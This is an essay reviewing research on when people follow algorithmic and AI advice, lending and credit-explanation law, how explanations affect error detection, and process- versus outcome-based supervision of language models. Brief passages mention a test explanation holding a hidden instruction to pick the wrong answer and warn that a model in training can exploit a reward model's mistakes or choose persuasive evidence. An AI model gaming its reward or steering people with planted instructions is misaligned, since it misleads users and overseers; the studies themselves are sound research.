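In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often prefer advice from algorithms. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. Participants also moved further toward advice labelled as algorithmic when they predicted the popularity of songs (37% versus 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% versus 26%).

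Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, mostly recruited through a mailing list for scholars of judgment and decision making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to follow the human advice more.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. Neither had the comparison groups in the earlier studies, and they also favored the algorithm or were roughly indifferent. A person opening an account with an automated investment service is in a similar position until the first fall in the market, which puts them in the position of participants in the earlier studies who had seen the model err.

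People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of participants chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent algorithm aversion may be people's overconfidence in their own judgment, since they also give too little weight to advice from other humans.

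Professionals may be particularly prone to this. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, so their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

People can show "appreciation" for algorithms and still follow them less than they should. In another experiment, participants moved only 34% of the way toward an algorithm's estimate after learning that it drew on the guesses of 314 people. Logg and colleagues calculate that they should have adopted the estimate completely.

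A later meta-analysis of 163 studies, described in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), helps explain the remaining differences. It found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't require attention to the individual. Forecasting share prices meets both conditions for many people, and MIT Sloan (2025) cites it as a task for which people readily turn to AI. Advice on whether to retire early probably doesn't meet the second condition, because it depends on a person's health, family and fear of running out of money.

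Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favorably to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the difference was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. Older experiments may therefore overstate how reluctant people are to use AI today.

But people are more willing to approve of AI advice than to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* summarizes a meta-analysis in which people who only evaluated advice saw AI and human advice as equally valid, while those who had to decide whether to follow it strongly preferred human advice.

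### A small amount of control

People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey told participants how far off a model's forecasts were on average, then asked them to choose between the model and their own judgment for 20 forecasts. Some had to accept the model's answers unchanged, while others could adjust each one within a limit. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the test with predictions of hourly bike rentals.

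The table shows how many participants chose the model. The last row is the bike rental experiment.

| Forecast | Fixed model | Adjustable model | Largest change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' math scores, in a laboratory | 32% | 76% | 10 percentiles |
| States' airline rankings, online | 47% | 75% | 5 ranks |
| Students' math scores, online | 47% | 68% | 2 percentiles |
| Bike rentals, online | 51% | 74% | 50 bikes |

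The amount of control people had hardly affected whether they chose the model. In the online study of math scores, 71% chose it when they could change its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% chose it when the limit was 2. On average, people changed the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, by 5 percentiles with the higher limit and 1.3 with the lower one.

If people wanted control only to make the forecasts more accurate, being allowed to adjust them by at most 2 percentiles should have appealed to them much less, because the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. People seem to value being able to adjust the forecasts for its own sake, much as they value a hearing that has little effect on the verdict. Control also made them more tolerant of mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues found that, after a first round of forecasts, people who had been able to adjust the model's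 forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to use the model again.

Participants did better with an adjustable model mainly because more of them used it. Letting them make large changes could undo the benefit. In the airline study, 77% chose the model when they could change half of its forecasts by any amount, but this group's forecasts were no more accurate overall than those of people offered the fixed model.

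Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could see how it worked. Half of their 280 participants saw graphs of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected the model's predictions. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those shown the graphs used it, compared with 60% of the others. This difference was not statistically significant, and the graphs didn't significantly improve people's forecasts either.

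Only 180 people faced the choice, too few to rule out a useful effect. The data are compatible with effects ranging from a drop of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18. Participants also saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose. Still, the experiment suggests that a little control over the answer matters more than a general understanding of how the model reaches it.

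Other interventions reduce algorithm aversion without involving reasons or accuracy. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. The changes they consider promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms, either of which a company could do even if its algorithm were bad.

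### When the decision is about money

In the bike and airline experiments, participants learned how far off the model was on average. Users of financial advice often don't know this, and may wait years to find out whether a particular recommendation was right. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Their 455 participants made eight decisions on subjects such as credit cards, debt and retirement. For each one, they chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then change their minds. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

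One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and then received none on two of the middle decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where Wolczynski and colleagues measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly, the selective AI raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident users tire of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with their own judgment, and that an AI that sometimes gives no advice lets them rest.

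The AI withheld advice at random, but participants believed it was choosing when to speak. The advice was equally sound in both groups, so the confident users were won over by the experience of selective advice and by what they had read about it, not by better advice. A company could get the same response by falsely claiming that its AI was selective.

The comparison may also exaggerate the value of withholding advice. Each decision had two good options. When the selective AI gave no advice, the other AI recommended one of these options, which could mean advising people who had already chosen the other to switch. Confident users may have objected to these unhelpful suggestions rather than to the amount of advice. Because there were two good options, switching on the last two decisions also didn't always improve the participant's choice.

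People may also use algorithms differently when they expect to justify a number to someone else. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) examines how this affects managers, who estimate values both to make business decisions and to report them to outsiders. The participants were 410 Mechanical Turk workers, not managers or accountants. They estimated the value of a house, half to decide whether to sell it and half to state its value on a loan application. They then received an estimate from either a real estate agent or an algorithm, and some learned that 90% of this advisor's estimates came within $5,000 of the sale price.

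For people deciding whether to sell, the accuracy figure raised the weight they gave the algorithm's advice from 0.53 to 0.65. For people applying for a loan, that weight was already 0.72 without the figure and was 0.70 with it, but the figure raised the weight they gave the human advisor's advice from 0.58 to 0.79.

Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who expect scrutiny value an algorithm because it seems objective, but also pay more attention to the 10% of cases it gets wrong. In another experiment, people told to aim for objectivity had a stronger relative preference for the algorithm than people told to aim for accuracy. This suggests people sometimes follow an algorithm because its advice is easy to defend, whether or not they think it is the most accurate.

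The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. Aghazadeh and colleagues report one-sided tests for their main predictions, and the main result is only just significant by the usual two-sided standard. The loan application also made people only slightly more concerned about justifying their use of the advice (3.82 compared with 3.44 on a seven-point scale).

### Customers, loan officers and real money

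Field experiments show how people use advice when their own or their employer's money is at stake. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), customers of a large European savings bank received investment advice from either an AI alone or an AI and a human banker, who had the final say on the advice. The banker's involvement didn't make the advice worse. Customers followed the joint advice more closely, especially for riskier investments, and were financially better off as a result.

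Yang and colleagues conclude that a human's involvement simply made the joint advice more appealing. A belief that it was more accurate didn't seem to be why customers followed it. The added appeal helped customers because the advice was good, but a banker's name could make bad advice more appealing too.

In lending, the professional receives the advice, and someone else is granted or refused the loan. *Rise of the Machines* describes an experiment that compared automated decisions with those of human underwriters at one of the ten largest auto lenders in the US. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates. Humans did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on complex and risky ones. The gap was larger where an underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

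Lenders may sometimes do better by overruling a model. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied lenders who used credit scores from an outside company's model, and gave a random half of them a slider for adjusting the scores. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that borrowers' late payments fell more, and their orders grew more, after lenders departed from the model's recommended credit limit.

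The slider resembles the adjustments in the forecasting experiments, but it may have improved decisions for a different reason. The students and online workers had only the data that the model had used, so they had little basis for correcting it. A lender may have information that the model lacks, such as news that a customer has just won a large contract. But the lenders chose which scores to adjust, so the results for those borrowers don't show that adjusting scores more often would also help.

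A study of small business loans supports this explanation. The lender, a financial technology company, relied on human experts until 2020 and then on AI alone until mid-2023, when it began letting loan officers decide with the AI's recommendation. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more "soft" information that is hard to put into numbers, such as an impression of how well an owner runs a business. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

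Officers could approve loans that the AI had rejected, so the company could learn whether those rejections were mistakes. It couldn't learn the same about the officers' own rejections. *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), a presentation of the study, explains that the analysis covers loans approved in 2024. If officers turned away good borrowers whom the AI would have accepted, the lost profit doesn't appear in the repayment records.

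ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by the information systems researcher Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question AI recommendations rather than accept them automatically. Increasing acceptance of the AI's advice would therefore have been the wrong goal there.

### When the law requires reasons

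Rejected applicants can't show that the lender was wrong by repaying the loan, but US law gives them a right to reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally require lenders to notify applicants of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Lenders must either state the main reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that an applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

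Under the official commentary on the American regulation, these must be the reasons that actually affected the decision. If a scoring system lowered an applicant's score because of the age of their car, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor mattered.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that lenders can't avoid this duty to give reasons by using an algorithm too complex to explain. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which don't depend on guidance. In November 2025 the bureau proposed changing Regulation B, including the rules on policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group, but the proposal left the duty to give reasons in place.

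EU data protection rules also entitle people to meaningful information about the logic behind decisions made without human involvement. Credit agencies could argue that they only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An AI advisor can therefore legally count as the decision-maker if people follow its advice closely enough.

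The court said more about explanations in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that such customers must be able to understand which of their data the assessment used and how. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, but telling customers how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

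The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and includes a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision. Its main requirements for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

A revised EU directive on consumer credit, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives people rights when a lender uses automated processing to assess their ability to repay. They can ask for a human to get involved, receive a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review of the decision.

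## When an explanation helps people catch errors and when it only persuades

A doctor or loan officer who can see an AI's reasons may notice bad ones and reject the advice. This is the best argument for preferring recognizable reasoning, because it doesn't require anyone to accept worse decisions.

To test whether explanations help people catch errors, experiments have to separate two effects. An explanation can make people more willing to accept advice in general, or it can help them tell right advice from wrong advice.

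### More acceptance or better discrimination

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 75 of them. Someone who follows 90% of the advice, whether right or wrong, follows 22.5 of the 25 errors. Someone who follows 90% of the right advice but 40% of the wrong advice follows only 10 of the errors. The table compares these two people with a skeptic who follows 60% of all the advice. Rejecting wrong advice leads to a correct decision here because each case has only two answers.

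| | Follows 60% of all advice | Follows 90% of all advice | Follows 90% of right and 40% of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 75) | 45 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Errors followed (out of 25) | 15 | 22.5 | 10 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 55 | 70 | 82.5 |

If an explanation persuades the skeptic to follow 90% of the advice, the skeptic makes 15 more correct decisions but also follows 7.5 more errors. In an experiment that measured only accuracy, the explanation would therefore appear to help the skeptic catch errors. But a person who can't tell right advice from wrong would do even better by following all of it, which gives 75 correct decisions. To beat the AI, people have to reject more wrong advice than right advice, even though right advice is three times as common.

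Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate the two effects with signal detection theory. Their measure of discrimination, called d′, is

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Following 90% of all advice gives 1.28 − 1.28, or 0. Following 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong gives 1.28 − (−0.25), or 1.53. An explanation that only persuades raises both shares and leaves d′ roughly where it was.

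### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people were asked to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. Those who had the model's help all saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, which used either two features, such as floor area, or eight. Others did not see the formula.

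People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions significantly more closely. The model made some large errors on apartments with unusual layouts, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula corrected these errors less than people with a black-box model did.

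The formula was a faithful explanation, so it didn't mislead people about the model. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted people from the odd layouts. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage disappeared when a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual. It was also absent in the third experiment, where people made their own estimates before seeing the model.

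In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge advice better when they can see which source of evidence it came from. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to decide whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable. A language model gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical specifications alone, and some saw written explanations.

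Participants who saw only the overall advice followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. Those who saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations followed 77.4% of the right advice and 64.6% of the wrong advice. Their decisions were more accurate (66.9% correct, compared with 61.8%), but they were only slightly better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ of 0.38, compared with 0.31). Most of the gain in accuracy came from following the AI more often, as with the skeptic.

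Seeing the separate verdicts mainly affected people when the verdicts agreed. It then raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80%, and the share of wrong advice they followed from 62.5% to 75%. Agreement did not indicate accuracy, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen listings for which the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in both.

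Participants couldn't have known that agreement between the verdicts meant nothing here, and in other systems it may well be a good sign. But anyone who finds agreement reassuring should also treat disagreement as a warning, and people hardly changed what they did when shown that the verdicts conflicted.

The written explanations may have been slightly more useful. They raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that people rejected fell from 40% to 37.7%, but that drop was not statistically significant. The experiment is too small to rule out that the explanations slightly helped people tell right advice from wrong. Across all the groups, people rejected about 21 pieces of right advice and 10 pieces of wrong advice per 100 decisions, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. This is a common result. Mishra and colleagues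 cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

### Explanations that people don't check

People can't catch an error in an explanation they haven't read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analyzed 283 people's predictions of which university students would drop out. Participants made a choice, saw advice from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the factors behind the advice as highlighted data, a bar chart or text.

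When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. The text explanations especially misled people with no AI experience, who switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). People with AI experience who saw the same kind of text switched 36.9% of the time when the AI was wrong and 51.1% when it was right.

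Spillner and colleagues ran this analysis after noticing how little attention participants paid to the explanations. They didn't run a statistical test on the split by experience and correctness. The text and bar-chart groups also took part in a later round, with a different model from the other groups, so the format may not be the only reason for the differences.

One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the incorrect answer, and 87% of participants missed it. The instruction appeared in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to keep reading. In general, people spent about half as long on the advice when it agreed with them. This saves time, but it means people give the least scrutiny to mistakes they share with the AI.

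Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, tested explanations that contained visible mistakes. They gave 218 people the CVs of six applicants for an office job, along with an algorithm's score for each. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how grades, English skills and other factors had affected each score. When a score was too low, the bars in its chart were too low as well. One chart showed an applicant's final grade sharply lowering their score, although the CV on the same page showed that the grade was above average.

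People who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores, by roughly 3 points out of 100 according to a calculation from the published correlation, although the charts should have made those scores easier to spot. The charts had little effect on how closely people followed accurate scores. People who saw them also felt that they understood the algorithm better, much as people overestimate how well they understand a dermatologist. Participants noticed many of the errors, but mainly because a score clashed with what they expected from the CV, and the charts didn't make that more likely.

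An explanation can also draw people's attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers, while an AI suggested changes to a shift schedule. Brief explanations, such as that a change would reduce overstaffing, raised the share of time people spent looking at the advice from 19% to 24%, while the share spent on the schedule itself fell from 73% to 65%.

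The staff accepted an average of 4.44 of six suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them. With a sample of 16, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and it didn't measure whether the staff accepted the right suggestions. But a mistake in the advice would show up in the schedule, for instance as a shift with too few nurses, so looking at the schedule less could make such mistakes harder to catch.

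Telling people how certain a forecast is may not help them decide when to rely on it. Rollwagen and colleagues added shaded bands to forecasts of staffing needs, with wider bands for less certain days. Many of the staff misread the bands and couldn't say which days were the least or most certain. The bands also made them less confident in their decisions.

Designers can instead require people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. Spillner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which this and similar measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though participants disliked the measures. Committing first may also make people stubborn. In Spillner and colleagues' own data, people who took longer over their first choice were less likely to change it.

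### What makes an explanation checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. The explanation has to point to evidence that people can check with less effort than solving the problem themselves, so spelling out the AI's reasoning isn't enough. For example, it takes most people a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. If an AI answers 83 and 97, they can confirm it with a single multiplication.

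The multiplication works as a check no matter how the AI found the numbers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats an explanation's usefulness as separate from its faithfulness and plausibility. A checkable explanation can help someone judge whether an answer is right even if it isn't faithful. Faithfulness matters more for predicting where a system will fail, as with the stroke system that relied on the make of scanner.

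The lung radiologists could easily check their tool's unexplained circles against the scan. It was much harder to check that the tool had missed nothing, because that meant reading the whole scan. An explanation that an applicant's postcode lowered their credit score may be completely accurate, but it doesn't help a loan officer find out whether the applicant will repay. Fok thinks that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation; a forecast of next year's share price, for example, can't be checked today.

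Evidence is often available in fact-checking. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false, and participants either used its verdict or asked for more research. They could open the two documents behind the verdict with one click. Some participants also read an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

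Participants used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones, and the explanations made no significant difference. Most people looked at the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Making the evidence easier to reach may have encouraged people to check, though these participants also knew their task was to evaluate the AI.

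Explanations partly replaced this checking. Participants without an explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for those with one. Participants with and without explanations judged the verdicts about equally well in this experiment, perhaps because the explanations summarized the documents.

The table compares how well people told right advice from wrong in three of these studies. The d′ values are calculated from the published averages. The student figures cover only cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first choice, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

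| Task and what people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 |
| Used cars, separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 |
| Students, text explanation, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% | 0.11 |
| Students, text explanation, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% | 0.36 |
| Fact-checking, documents only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
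| Fact-checking, documents and explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |

People were best at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice when they could read the evidence, and adding explanations barely changed this ability (d′) in either the car or the fact-checking study. But every participant in the fact-checking study had access to the documents, so the study can't show that the documents caused the better discrimination. The claims may have been easier to judge than car prices.

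Evidence can also persuade people for bad reasons. Warren and colleagues left out the documents' sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was reputable. A reader can check that a document supports a verdict and still not know whether the document is true. This would be a particular problem if a model had learned to choose evidence that wins approval.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

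An AI can persuade people without giving reasons. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about minor details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could decline to answer any of them. In one experiment, people declined 44% of the questions when they had no AI, but only 3% when they could ask one.

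The advice made people less accurate and much more confident. Across the experiments without money at stake, the share of questions they answered correctly fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with AI rated theirs at 76 and got 10% right.

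Marcoccia and colleagues also paid participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. When participants were reminded of this before every question, they asked the AI less often and answered more accurately. But they still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% among people without AI. The pattern was similar when the advice appeared automatically.

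Saying "I don't know" less often can be reasonable. Under that payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Following an AI that is right 75% of the time would earn an average of 5 cents per question, so someone who believed the AI was that good had reason to answer. Fok similarly distinguishes judging people's reliance on AI by whether the advice was right from judging it by whether following the advice was a reasonable strategy.

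Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test what happens when the AI is usually right, and several stronger models often answered most of the film questions correctly. Their results still show that people can lose a useful sense of what they don't know when an answer is available. A doctor who would have ordered another test because the scan was unclear might not after reading a confident diagnosis.

### Combining judgments instead of giving advice

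Berger and colleagues propose a way to use an AI's answers without asking anyone to evaluate its advice. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides.

Agreement is evidence here if the person and the AI tend to make different mistakes. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 52.5% of cases and both are wrong in 7.5%, so when they agree they are right 87.5% of the time. The two verdicts in the used-car experiment offered no such assurance because they came from one model. People and AI find some of the same cases hard, so their agreement is less reliable in practice than this calculation suggests.

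Berger and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. It was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It also did better than advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons.

The advantage came from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person was wrong. People who received advice switched to the AI's correct answer in 34% of these cases, while an independent second person agreed with the AI in 71%. In another 13, the AI was wrong and the person was right. Advised people kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. At these rates, the 34 disagreements would lead to about 17 or 18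 correct decisions with advice and 21 with a second person.

The method worked badly when people had little skill. It did worse than explained advice in three comparisons, all involving spotting fake hotel reviews. On that task, people alone were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. A second person's guess adds little there, and people would have done better by following the AI more often.

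Berger and colleagues simulated the method by recombining judgments people had already made, so they haven't shown how it would work in a hospital or court. The method would also need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Some of its advantage may come from that extra opinion, since it was compared with one advised person, not two. A hospital could limit the cost by having junior doctors make the first judgment and senior ones settle only the disagreements.

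The radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed also formed a judgment before looking at the AI's, but each then had to choose between the two. In Berger and colleagues' method, someone with no earlier answer to defend makes that choice. At least one person always reaches the final answer without seeing the AI's, so that person can explain their own reasons to a patient who asks.

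## How process-based and outcome-based supervision train a model

The experiments so far changed what people saw of an AI's advice or how they used it. Developers can also change the advice itself by choosing what to reward during training.

Suppose a developer wants a language model to answer questions such as how many tablets are left in a box of 20 after a patient takes 2 tablets twice a day for 3 days. The model writes a solution, which consists of a chain of thought (its intermediate reasoning) followed by an answer. A grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, then scores the solution. Training makes the model more likely to write solutions that scored well and less likely to write ones that scored badly. The developer repeats this over thousands of problems.

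In outcome-based supervision, the grader looks only at the final answer:

outcome reward = 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

In process-based supervision, the grader looks at each step. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, use a simple version:

process reward = correct steps ÷ total steps

The table shows what two solutions to the tablet problem would earn.

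| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 tablets a day | 2 × 2 = 4 tablets a day |
| Step 2 | 4 × 3 = 12 tablets in three days | 4 × 3 = 12 tablets in three days |
| Step 3 | 20 − 12 = 8 tablets left | 20 − 12 = 7 tablets left |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 |
| Process reward, judging each step on its own | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Process reward, counting only steps before the first mistake | 0 | 2/3 |

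Solution A adds tablets to doses when it should multiply them, but still gets the right answer because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are equal. For a patient who takes 2 tablets three times a day, the same method would give 5 tablets instead of 6. Outcome-based training still makes the model more likely to write solution A, including its false step. It also makes the model less likely to write solution B, although only the last subtraction is wrong.

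The effect of process-based training depends on how the grader scores the steps. Steps 2 and 3 of solution A are fine if the grader accepts step 1, so judging each step on its own produces a tie. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treated every step from the first major mistake onward as incorrect, which would put B ahead. Palandye and colleagues' grader, a program that compares the number in each step with a reference solution, would probably give solution A full marks because 4 is the right number.

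Rewards for individual steps also let training treat parts of a solution differently. When Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers, their model wrote 96 complete solutions to each problem, and they trained it to imitate ones with correct final answers. When they trained on steps, the model wrote 96 candidates for the first step, a grader picked the best, and the model continued from there until it reached an answer. They then trained the model to imitate the chosen steps. A model trained this way can learn from the sound beginning of solution B without learning its ending.

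### Scoring steps automatically

People can't grade every step of every solution a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to do it. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is right. A process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the question and the earlier steps. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the two as

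p = ORM(q, x)

pₜ = PRM([q, x₁ … xₜ₋₁], xₜ)

where q is the question, x is the whole solution and xₜ is its step number t.

To rank whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Five steps that each score 0.95 give

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77

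so a solution can look safe at every step and still have nearly a one-in-four chance of containing a mistake. Multiplying slightly favors short solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, which ranks below five steps at 0.91 (0.62). Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, but it made little difference to how often Lightman and colleagues picked a right answer (77.6%, compared with 78.2%).

A process reward model needs examples of good and bad steps. Lightman and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. They mainly chose solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because these had to contain a mistake the model had missed. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

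A computer can also produce the labels. Math-Shepherd, a method described in *LeanPRM* (2026), has a model finish a solution many times from a given step and uses the results to estimate how good the step was. This needs no human labels, but it measures whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is true. After the false first step of solution A, nearly every attempt would reach 8 tablets, so the step would get a high score. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, make the same objection to such methods in general.

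*LeanPRM* gets its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Most actions of an AI agent, such as a web search, can't be checked this way. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers have to estimate the value of such actions from what eventually happens. It also warns that a process reward model's scores are still a model's judgments, so a system in training can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

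### Two ideas with the same name

People use "process supervision" for two different ideas. In most machine learning research, it means using scores for individual steps to help a model get more answers right. Researchers judge the method by its final answers, and the step scores can themselves come from final answers, as Math-Shepherd's do.

In 2022, Ought proposed a stricter standard, under which developers should avoid training a system to achieve distant results at all and should reward only steps that people judge in advance to be good. By this standard, Math-Shepherd is a form of outcome supervision, because it scores a step by what happens later. Lightman and colleagues cite Ought's essay as a reason to think their method is safer, but the experiments that made process supervision well known tested it as a way to get more right answers.

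### The early mathematics experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their most outcome-based model had five worked examples in its prompt and then learned only from whether its answers were right. Their simplest process-based model learned to imitate human-written solutions. Each model generated 96 solutions per problem and submitted one, chosen either by majority vote on the answer or with the help of a reward model. The last column of the table shows how many of the correct answers came from solutions with at least one false step.

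| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
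| Imitation, then rewards from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

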